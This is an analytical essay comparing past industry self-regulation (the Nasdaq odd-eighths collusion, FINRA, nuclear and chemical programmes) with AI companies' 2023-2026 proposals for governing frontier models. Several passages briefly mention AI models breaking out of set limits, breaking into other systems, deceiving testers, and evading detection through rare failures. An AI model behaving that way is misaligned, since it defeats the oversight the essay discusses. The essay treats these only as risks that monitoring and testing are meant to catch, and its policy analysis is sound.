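The worst failure of the system came to light in 1994. American share prices then moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Dealers on Nasdaq, the market that the NASD owned and policed, quoted one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it, and kept the difference. Two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, studied 1991 quotes for 100 of Nasdaq's most active shares and found that dealers in 70 of them, including Apple, almost never quoted a price ending in an odd number of eighths.

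If every quote is an even number of eighths, the smallest gap between the buying and selling prices is 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged prices would lose $250 to the dealers, instead of $125 with a gap of one eighth. Some shares had dozens of competing dealers, any of whom could have won business by offering a price an eighth better. Christie and Schultz compared these shares with similar ones on the New York and American exchanges, where dealers used all the eighths, and could find no innocent explanation. When newspapers reported the findings in May 1994, dealers in Microsoft and several other large shares began to use odd eighths almost overnight, and the gap roughly halved. Economists working for the industry objected that people naturally round prices, but people do not usually all give up such a habit at once.

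In July 1996 the Justice Department accused 24 large firms of keeping up the convention, partly by telephoning and harassing dealers who broke it. The firms settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to record some of their traders' calls. The following month the SEC censured the NASD. It found that the NASD had seen signs of the convention without properly investigating them, and that the dealers had too much influence over the NASD. The association had, however, energetically disciplined small firms whose quick computer trading cost the dealers money. The SEC made the NASD spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and give the public more say in its governance. Investors who sued the dealers won more than $1 billion in settlements.

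The dealers enforced their convention against quoting odd eighths with only telephone calls and rudeness, the sort of informal pressure that did little to reduce the chemical industry's emissions. But a dealer's odd-eighth quote appeared at once on every rival's screen, and the dealer needed to trade with those rivals the next day. A chemical company that failed to control its emissions faced nothing comparable. Peer pressure depends on peers seeing a breach and caring about it, and they care more when it costs them money.

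Compulsory membership and federal supervision did not prevent any of this, and may have made it worse in one respect. The state had made the NASD's rules binding, so whoever controlled the NASD could use its power against their competitors, and the small trading firms could not escape its discipline by leaving. Although the SEC had supervised the NASD for more than fifty years, two professors noticed the problem first, using price data.

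### FINRA in court

American courts have generally allowed Congress to give a private body public tasks if a government agency keeps control of it. Brokers facing discipline have recently tested how much control the agency must keep. In 2023 FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, in a fast-track proceeding for allegedly ignoring an earlier order. Alpine argued that FINRA was exercising government power through people who were not government officers.

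In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could continue its case against Alpine but could not expel the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges reasoned that expulsion would probably put a brokerage out of business at once, so a later appeal would come too late. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. That month it also upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company does the calculations for the Federal Communications Commission, on the grounds that the commission makes the final decisions.

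Another challenge concerns fines. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks to fine someone for fraud. Brokers have since argued that FINRA, which works under the SEC, should need a jury too. FINRA has long answered constitutional objections by pointing out that it is private. Thomas notes that this is also why people it investigates lack the protection against self-incrimination that they would have in a criminal case.

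FINRA's best defenses against the two challenges conflict. It can best defend its expulsions by stressing that the SEC closely controls it, but its best defense for not using juries is that it is independent. Harsher penalties need more public supervision to survive in court, and that supervision takes time, which self-regulation is partly meant to save.

### What else differed between the industries

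INPO probably did better than Responsible Care partly because a regulator backed it, but the two industries also differed in ways unrelated to government. When INPO began, about 55 companies ran or were building American reactors, few enough for their chief executives to know each other. Responsible Care had up to 160 members in an industry of about 1,500 firms.

American utilities were also local monopolies, and their state regulators usually let them pass costs on to customers. Unlike a chemical company, a utility could spend more on safety without losing sales to one that spent less. This might have been the main reason INPO succeeded, and later events provide a partial test. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of their reactors to companies that had to compete. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety at these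 plants did not get worse, and by some measures improved. So INPO and the NRC together did not need monopolies to work, at least once the system was established.

A more troubling difference is that safe operation and profit mostly go together at a nuclear plant. An unexpected shutdown is dangerous and can also cost the owner about a million dollars a day in lost electricity. Many of INPO's recommendations were therefore things a sensible owner wanted to do anyway, much like the accident prevention that Responsible Care seems to have helped with. Toxic emissions and dealers' profits are harder cases because the firms gained from what the rules were supposed to stop. The state gave stockbrokers far more backing than chemical makers, but the NASD still took the dealers' side where their interests conflicted most with their customers', until outsiders forced it to stop.

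## What AI companies have proposed

AI companies first looked to the nuclear industry for a model, but they chose the UN's inspectors rather than INPO. In May 2023 *Governance of superintelligence*, a short statement by OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said that the most advanced AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Companies have since proposed an agency like the one that certifies aircraft, a body like FINRA, and an international forum. By early December 2026 they had founded three bodies, none of which can penalise a firm, and six companies had signed an accord with the White House. The other proposals had not yet been carried out.

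### The inspectorate and the forum of 2023

IAEA inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. If they find a breach, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council but can't punish it. The agency OpenAI proposed would have had more power. It could have inspected systems, required audits and restricted how companies released their models, but only for projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. OpenAI's statement did not say who would pay for the agency or how governments might agree to create it. It suggested that companies start by adopting some of the requirements voluntarily and that individual countries then turn them into law.

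In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that build frontier models can join, and they fund it. The Forum publishes advice on safety testing and helped to raise more than $10 million for outside research. In 2025 its members also agreed to tell one another about threats and weaknesses they find.

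Members of the Frontier Model Forum test their own models. The Forum has no inspectors, governments have no seat on it, and a member that ignores its advice risks little except perhaps its reputation among the other members. That makes it weaker than the early Responsible Care programme, which at least required chemical companies to assess themselves every year.

### Shared formats and certificates

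Two newer bodies write technical specifications. One is the Agentic AI Foundation, formed on 9 December 2025 by the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts shared software projects. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using other software. Anthropic gave the foundation its Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to connect to that software. OpenAI contributed a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent program called goose.

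In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, the board's chair, Nalley (2026), counted 146 members by February, including Huawei, Hitachi and JPMorgan Chase. Eight founding "platinum" members each have one seat on the technical committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews them. The next tier, gold, has a representative on the governing board. Outsiders can watch the committee's meetings, but the arrangement is less equal than the IETF's, where anyone can subscribe to a mailing list and object.

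In January 2026 the foundation released an extension to MCP that lets a tool show forms and charts inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked on it together, and both ChatGPT and Claude adopted it. The foundation doesn't need sanctions to enforce coordination rules like these, because a developer who ignores MCP can't easily connect a tool to the agents that use it.

The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation announced on 17 June 2026, is closer to ship classification. It will write criteria that outsiders can use to check AI systems. The Linux Foundation's *Linux Foundation Launches Appia Foundation to Establish Standardized Conformity Specifications* (2026) lists thirteen initial members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Ericsson, Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric, but not Anthropic. Some other members would profit from demand for certificates, such as Nemko, a testing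 company, and Armilla AI, which wants to insure AI systems.

Appia's specifications are divided into modules so that companies can reuse each other's evidence of compliance. Suppose a bank buys a loan-screening system that a software firm built on a Google model. Google would show that its model complies with the modules that cover models. The software firm would pass on that evidence and show only that its own additions comply. The bank would be responsible for how it uses the system.

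According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, third parties will check conformity to Appia's specifications, and the specifications should help institutions in different countries trust each other's work. Appia will not punish anyone, but if large customers start asking for proof of conformity in their contracts, a supplier without it could lose sales, much as an independent tanker owner outside TOVALOP had trouble finding cargo. Appia covers AI in general, from factory equipment to bank software, and most of its members do not build frontier models.

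### OpenAI's blueprint

In June 2026 the companies' proposals shifted to American law. Early that month President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for the government to vet developers' most advanced models for up to a month before release.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), OpenAI proposed a federal law that would build on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Once the law was in place, Congress would stop states from regulating the same risks. Companies would have to test for severe risks, publish their safety plans, protect their models from theft, report serious incidents and hire an independent auditor every year.

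The main tester would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US Commerce Department that already evaluates some models by agreement with their developers. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The company would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the company could release the model without penalty.

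CAISI would also certify private assessors, who would periodically examine the largest developers, including the powerful models that they use only internally. Congress would fund CAISI, and developers would pay the auditors they hired. The blueprint calls for "enforceable consequences" but doesn't specify them. Its only specific sanction is that federal agencies would not use frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation.

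Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that the evaluation would bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up with their releases. If CAISI were underfunded, it would miss its deadlines and the requirement would lapse in practice. Khan also notes that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", a term on which several of its duties depend, and that the yearly audit would largely test a company against its own safety framework. The blueprint also sets no threshold for the most capable models, so it is not yet clear which firms it covers, though OpenAI later said, in September, that it had in mind only a handful of well-resourced laboratories.

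### Anthropic's agency

Anthropic published a plan eight days after OpenAI's. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wanted a regulator for frontier AI something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. He wrote that models should go through testing and auditing, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fell short. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

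Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, a threshold that the EU's AI Act also uses. The rules would apply only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. A start-up that trained a model above that threshold but earned $50 million and spent $300 million on research would be exempt. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, with input from industry, academics and civil society.

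Developers would have to test their own models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and AI that automates AI research and so speeds up the other three. They would also have to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the tests. The government would work with industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they had enough money and access to models. Companies that broke the rules would face fines tied to their worldwide revenue, with higher fines for repeat violations.

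Under Anthropic's proposal for a power to block model releases, policymakers could begin with a lighter approach and adapt it as models improved and more evaluators became available. Anthropic also wanted legal safeguards against misuse of the power. Press accounts make the power sound more immediate. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a comparison of the companies' plans, describes an agency that could stop a release from the first day. Anthropic was stricter than OpenAI on state laws, because it opposed overriding them unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal.

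Two days later, on 12 June, the government used a different kind of blocking power, an export-control order that restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models. The company took them offline. Anthropic replied that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (WDIV, 2026). It did not think this order met that standard. It restored one of the models, Fable 5, at the start of July.

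### The G7 lunch and Altman's forum

On 17 June, less than a week after the export order, the leaders of the G7 countries had lunch with AI executives at their summit in France. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Altman was the first chief executive to speak, and that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also attended. The group discussed an international forum, perhaps led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models.

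Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters the countries and companies were coalescing around the idea, and that standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models. The other governments had just seen Washington cut off that access, so the offer must have had some appeal. But most of this account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in describing a friendly discussion as agreement. An OpenAI official also said Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The board includes finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and its recommendations are not binding unless national authorities adopt them.

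Altman proposed a US-led international forum to set global AI standards in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes the main points. The forum would include government representatives and independent technical experts. It would set standards, analyse what models can do and how dangerous they are, and make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules". He again named the IAEA as a model, along with international aviation and financial standards.

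OpenAI's first proposal, in 2023, relied on inspectors who could restrict a company's releases, whereas the forum's sanction would be to withhold access to the best models. This could work on a country or company that has no such model, but would do much less to a laboratory that builds its own. Altman nevertheless wanted the forum to be a "governance mechanism over the labs". Axios adds access to markets as a second source of leverage. Losing that would affect the laboratories more, but only governments can close a market. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question, since outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. Altman's plan does not settle who would pay for the forum.

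### Hassabis's standards body

Later in July Hassabis proposed a body modelled on FINRA, described in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Industry would provide most of the money, which would have to be substantial because the body would need expensive computers and would compete with AI companies for staff. Most of its board would be independent experts, such as winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats. The body would answer to the US government.

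At first, companies would voluntarily give the body their models up to 30 days before release, and its staff would test them for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

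The rules would cover every model that reached the frontier on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, whatever its country of origin and whether its weights were private or open. A Chinese company that wanted American customers, for example, would have to submit its model to an American body and might have no representation on that body's board.

In its first stage, Hassabis's body would lack FINRA's compulsory membership and legal backing, so it would begin much more like WANO, whose reviews are voluntary. Most of its eventual power would come from the second stage, which would need the government to act.

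Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the proposal, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Hassabis said that talks with the administration had been encouraging and that he hoped to have the body working before the end of 2026.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

By September OpenAI had promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support" (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane still wanted Congress to make safety rules mandatory, and presented the industry's standards as an addition to them. The company's first priority was monitoring, so that developers would notice when a model broke out of the limits they had set. Lehane also announced support for four California bills, including one to designate independent organisations that could assess AI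 risks.

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) also reports that the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had just accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

The other known details of the plan come from unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report and later ones. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write standards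 for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to provide it did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

The reports omit the terms that matter most for judging the Authority, including what it could do to a company that broke its rules, who would sit on its board, how it would raise money, and whether any company beyond the founders would have to comply. The plan is modeled on FINRA but has no counterpart to the SEC, which oversees FINRA. Hassabis's version gave that role to a federal agency, and its voluntary first stage was supposed to lead to a legal requirement.

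Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI are not among the three founding companies. In July Axios had heard that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was writing his own memo on regulation. The Authority had apparently not launched by 6 December 2026.

### The White House accord

Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, five days after The Information's report. President Trump and leaders of the three companies behind the Authority also signed it. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind.

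*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and release frontier models. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor checks the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

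The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This overlaps with the Authority's job, though half of the accord's signatories are not founders of the Authority. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign the accord.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, it might one day make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the signatures showed that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

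The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and the White House published a set of deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committee is softer, with each company saying only that it "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

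A company could meet all of these dates without anyone having examined a model, because there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. Each company also hires its own auditor, as shipowners hire classification societies. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord provides no penalty if the board does nothing. But unlike the voluntary plans, the accord has dates published by the government, so it will be easy to see in January which companies missed them.

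### The terms side by side

The plans differ most in what happens when testers find a serious danger, such as a model about to be released that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could stop the release. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the company could release the model anyway if it published the findings and its response. Hassabis's body could only advise in its first stage, but in its second the model would be shut out of the American market. Under the accord, the auditor would tell the company's own board. The Frontier Model Forum would probably learn of the finding only if the company chose to share it.

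| Body or plan | Status in early December 2026 | Reach | Firms covered | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's IAEA-like agency, 2023 | Proposed | International | Projects above a capability or computing threshold | Would have to create it |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Launched | American founders and members | Members, all of them frontier developers | None |
| Agentic AI Foundation, 2025 | Launched | International membership, American host | Anyone who adopts its formats | None |
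| Appia Foundation, 2026 | Launched | International membership, American host | Any firm in the AI supply chain that chooses to comply | None |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Proposed | American | Developers of the most capable models, threshold undefined | Legislates and evaluates, but can't block |
| Anthropic's agency, June 2026 | Proposed | American | Large firms with models above 10²⁵ calculations | Legislates and can block releases |
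| Altman's forum, July 2026 | Proposed, after discussion at the G7 | International, led by the US | Countries and companies that take part | Members of the forum |
| Hassabis's body, July 2026 | Proposed | American, but covers foreign models | All frontier models, including open-weight ones | Oversees it and later makes the tests compulsory |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned, with most terms only reported | Not stated, American founders | Not stated | None |
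| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed, first deadlines on 31 December | American | Six signatories | Signed it and publishes deadlines |

| Body or plan | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who tests | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's IAEA-like agency | The agency | Not stated | Its inspectors | Limits on releases |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members | Members | Each company tests its own models | None |
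| Agentic AI Foundation | Members and project maintainers | Members | Nobody, though a faulty tool fails to connect | None needed |
| Appia Foundation | Members | Members | Outside assessors | None, though customers may ask for proof |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress and CAISI | Taxpayers for CAISI, developers for auditors | CAISI and certified assessors | Publicity, loss of federal use, other penalties unspecified |
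| Anthropic's agency | Congress and the agency | Developers for evaluators, with other funding unsettled | Developers, then independent evaluators | Blocked releases and fines tied to revenue |
| Altman's forum | Governments and experts | Not stated | The forum's experts | Loss of access to models |
| Hassabis's body | The body, under a mostly independent board | Mostly industry | Its own staff | None at first, later exclusion from the US market |
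| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The Authority | Not stated | Auditors it certifies would have a part | Not stated |
| White House accord | Each company, with regular joint meetings | Each company | An internal team and a hired auditor | None |

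## Do the precedents carry over to AI

Naming a plan after FINRA or the IAEA does not give it their powers. A body founded by AI companies could restrain its founders only if most of these claims were true:

1. Companies would keep its rules even when breaking them paid better.
2. Somebody could detect a breach.
3. The body could withhold something that companies need.
4. People outside the industry would accept its right to make rules.
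5. The founders could not turn the rules against their rivals.
6. The rules would reach companies in other countries, including China.

A body that only writes formats for AI agents can do without most of these, but rules on testing models or slowing down are restraint rules and need them. Writers on private governance of AI disagree mainly about how much state help such rules need.

### Private standards as a second-best choice

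Mueller and Yoo give the state the smallest role. They think voluntary standards work better than regulation as governments actually practise it, though they don't claim that standards are ideal. They follow the economist Harold Demsetz, who warned against rejecting a workable arrangement because it falls short of one that nobody can build. They prefer standards because companies can try several approaches before settling on one, the people who know the technology write the rules, and the rules change faster and apply across borders more easily.

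Their best evidence is of AI changing faster than the rules written for it. European officials spent over a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would serve a particular use, and had to rework the draft when ChatGPT appeared. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with far less computing.

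Mueller and Yoo would leave government to hold companies to the standards they say they follow, police anticompetitive conduct, and maintain the threat of regulation. They admit they mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation, which leaves out the mixed arrangements other writers prefer.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) think that both of Mueller and Yoo's options fail. Laws on AI have a "technical deficit" because they require "fair" systems without specifying what a program must do to be fair, whereas Canada's toy rules specify how fast a flame may travel along a doll's fabric. Leaving the details to industry standards bodies creates a "democratic deficit" because unelected engineers then make political choices.

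One proposed solution is a market in regulation. A government would set the result it wants and license several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of them. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and lose their licences if they missed the government's target. In one version, a panel of experts would license testing companies that could give "high confidence" that a model doesn't help terrorists make biological weapons. Developers of frontier models, open or closed, would have to hire one of these companies by a set date.

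Hadfield and Clark see several risks in having AI companies hire private regulators licensed by government. If only two or three companies build a type of AI, they are too few to keep several regulators in business, and frontier AI is close to that point. Regulators may also go easy on their clients. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and American aviation officials supervised Boeing too weakly before the 737 MAX crashes. The scheme therefore needs a government willing to withdraw licences. Clark works for Anthropic, whose models these regulators would test.

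### A self-regulator with legal powers

Thomas would build on the Frontier Model Forum. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain levels of computing, revenue and research spending to join the Forum. Each member would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. If a model scored too high on a test of biological danger, its developer would have to pass further tests before releasing it. The Forum could suspend a model, fine its developer or, in extreme cases, bar the company from operating. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could sue.

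Thomas thinks regulatory markets would turn into something similar, because the government would have to run its own tests to check that private regulators' results were valid, duplicating their work. That is a fair point about cost, but Hadfield and Clark's extra layer has a purpose, since under Thomas's plan the companies would sit on the board that judges them.

*Governing AI Without Agencies* describes a slower route. Recent court rulings have weakened federal agencies, so self-regulation will probably come first, with government purchasing rules to reward it and legislation later.

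### Two replies to the companies' offers

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) is a response to the June summit in France. Its advice to governments is to take up the companies' idea of common standards on two conditions: government and civil society must take part, and the result must be binding. Brookings also wants the standards to cover conduct in the market, such as whether the companies that control models and computing power let smaller developers use them. The companies would probably like that part least. (Google and Meta are donors to Brookings, which says they did not influence the piece.)

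In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept Hassabis's FINRA-like model but want to split the work three ways. Funding for the rules on what counts as safe would come only from outside the industry. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of public service, such as the defence research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would run the tests.

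They also raise a problem that FINRA never had. A body that tests every leading model before release will discover things that hostile governments want to know, so it will attract spies. They propose setting rules in advance for handling secret findings. The public would see ratings, the company would get confidential reports, and a few cleared officials would get the classified details. They warn that without such rules the body could become a branch of the intelligence services.

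### Keeping rules that cost money

American nuclear operators accepted demanding inspections because an accident at one plant threatened them all. Chemical makers in Responsible Care also shared a reputation, but they cut pollution no faster than firms outside the programme. Like the nuclear operators, AI companies have reason to fear an accident at a rival, but they compete much harder than electricity monopolies did. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee on new models because it saw little sense in one-sided promises "if competitors are blazing ahead".

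Mueller and Yoo concede that some standards cost money and bring no quick return. They expect companies to adopt them anyway, partly because a court may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. Thomas answers that a company liable for a catastrophe would go bankrupt long before paying the damages, so it will give the risk too little weight.

Mueller and Yoo's better argument is that companies will restrain themselves to avoid regulation. The same fear got shipowners to agree to the Hague Rules, but it restrains companies only while they believe in the threat. Kahn (2026) notes in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Trump administration has repeatedly said it does not want to license AI. Much of the threat must therefore come from the states, and OpenAI has asked Congress to stop them from regulating the same risks. If Congress did so in return for a weak federal law, the companies would have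 much less reason to keep expensive promises.

### Finding a breach

Visiting engineers from INPO knew that the Peach Bottom nuclear plant was badly run long before the regulator closed it. In Gujarat, auditors whom the factories chose and paid reported polluted air as clean. Paying AI auditors independently would address part of the problem, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is still no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. Models soon reach the top scores on the tests, results come without margins of error, and a developer may change a model soon after it is certified. Testers also see only what the company shows them, under agreements that cover one release at a time.

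Rare failures are especially hard to find. Suppose a model gives real help with a weapon in one out of 100,000 attempts. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 99 percent chance of seeing no failures, and would need roughly 300,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The same model, with millions of users, would fail regularly.

Nguyen and colleagues would tie company funding to guaranteed access to models, including those a company uses only internally, so that the company couldn't quietly withdraw the funding or the access. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes a modest start in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own tests on the other's models, though only on those already available to the public.

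Hadfield and Clark want regulators to judge results, while Thomas prefers to judge whether a company followed the required steps, which is easier to check. Judging results works better for driverless cars, because a government can count crashes. It works less well for biological weapons, because attacks will hopefully never happen and there would be no results to judge. But checking procedures may not work either, since outside audits made no detectable difference in Responsible Care. A testing body for AI would need to check procedures and also try hard to make the models misbehave, and for now neither would justify much confidence.

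### Something to withhold

SWIFT can badly hurt a bank by cutting it off, but Citibank failed to force other banks onto its own message system because they had an alternative. A leading AI company is more like those other banks, because it trains its own models and would lose little by leaving a club of its competitors.

An AI developer needs chips, data centres, customers, and permission to sell in large countries. Felstead notes that single companies dominate the manufacture of advanced chips and of the machines that make them, but these companies are not AI developers. If AI developers persuaded a chip maker to cut off a rival that ignored their safety rules, they would be organising a boycott, which could break competition law.

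Customers and insurers could put some pressure on AI companies, as they do on shipowners. A bank may refuse to buy software without a certificate, but it is less likely to refuse an uncertified model that is the most capable on the market when its competitors are using it.

The writers who want binding rules therefore rely on the state to enforce them. Federal law would back Thomas's Forum, and governments would license Hadfield and Clark's regulators. Brookings points to the Financial Action Task Force, whose blacklist makes it harder for listed countries to do business with foreign banks, and to the Basel Committee, whose bank capital rules are enforced by national regulators. (Brookings says the G7 created the Basel Committee after 2008, but central bank governors set it up in 1974.) Public officials run both bodies, so they are good evidence that international standards can work when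 governments enforce them, but not that companies could enforce standards alone.

### Acceptance by outsiders

Mueller and Yoo find ICANN encouraging because it still runs the domain name system despite constant complaints that the companies selling names have too much influence. The GBDe, a forum of e-commerce companies, also had powerful members, but legislatures ended up writing the binding rules.

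Hadfield and Clark's first concern is that AI standards decide questions on which people disagree. Private engineers could write standards for steam boilers in the 1830s because everybody agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about how much discrimination an automated hiring system may risk. Adding members to a standards committee doesn't make it answerable to voters. The public can't easily get access to the standards either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of ISO's AI standards, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

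Mueller and Yoo share the complaint about ISO, and their remedy is better procedure. If civil society groups make up 15 percent of a committee and most of them object to a proposal, the committee can still declare consensus when nearly everyone else agrees and has made a real effort to meet the objections. Requiring consensus within each group separately would prevent this. They also support paying for poorer groups to take part.

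Rules against catastrophic dangers seem closer to boiler standards than rules on hiring do, since hardly anyone wants AI to help with biological weapons. But someone still has to set the limits. A Chinese standard for chatbots requires them to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions they should refuse, and at most 5 percent of a set they should answer. Engineers can measure both rates, but choosing the questions and percentages is a political decision, which the government controls in China. A body of AI companies that set similar limits for questions about viruses would be deciding how much legitimate medical research to obstruct.

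Nguyen and colleagues would give seats to allied governments and public interest groups from the start. They doubt that the EU, the UK, South Korea or Japan would otherwise accept an American body funded by the industry. They also expect the public to distrust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs and privacy.

### Start-ups and open-weight developers

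The mobile operators' association, the GSMA, wrote eSIM rules that protected operators from losing customers, and changed its voting rules only after the US Justice Department investigated. The ship classification societies in IACS, by contrast, published their entry test under pressure from the European Commission and soon admitted new members. Critics fear that AI companies will behave like the operators and write testing rules that only they can afford to meet.

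The companies answer that only a few firms would be covered. OpenAI refers to a handful of laboratories, and Anthropic's plan exempts developers below certain levels of revenue and research spending. Thomas adds that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance is "not a meaningful moat".

Thresholds protect start-ups but move the burden to medium-sized companies. If the required tests cost $30 million a year and apply to any company with AI revenue above $500 million, a company just over the threshold would spend almost 6% of its AI revenue on them, a larger share than bigger companies would.

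| AI revenue | Cost of tests | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $490 million | None | 0% |
| $510 million | $30 million | 5.9% |
| $20 billion | $30 million | 0.15% |

Companies have to start paying just as they grow large enough to challenge the leaders. Charging in proportion to revenue would remove most of this effect, and none of the companies' plans would be hard to amend that way. Thomas's argument about billions is also weaker than it looks if others can repeat what DeepSeek did with less computing.

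Open-weight models are harder to fit into such a regime. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, a governing body cannot suspend it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so stricter tests before publication are reasonable. But a developer that gives its model away may earn very little, and a revenue threshold could then exempt it however dangerous the model was. Without a threshold, a small laboratory would pay as much as Google. Stricter rules on open-weight models would also suit companies that sell access to closed ones, so it matters a great deal who votes on them. Hassabis's plan gives open-source developers seats on the board. Requiring a separate majority on each side, as the GSMA now does, would be a stronger safeguard.

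### Reaching China

Internet protocols spread to every country because a network that ignored them could not connect to the others. When governments used SWIFT to exclude Russian banks, Russia already had a substitute and China was building one. AI rules will spread less easily than protocols because, as Mueller and Yoo acknowledge, an AI system still works if systems in other countries follow different rules. They also worry that governments will steer private committees. At the body that sets mobile phone standards, representatives of Chinese companies reportedly had to prove that they had voted for Huawei's candidate in a leadership election.

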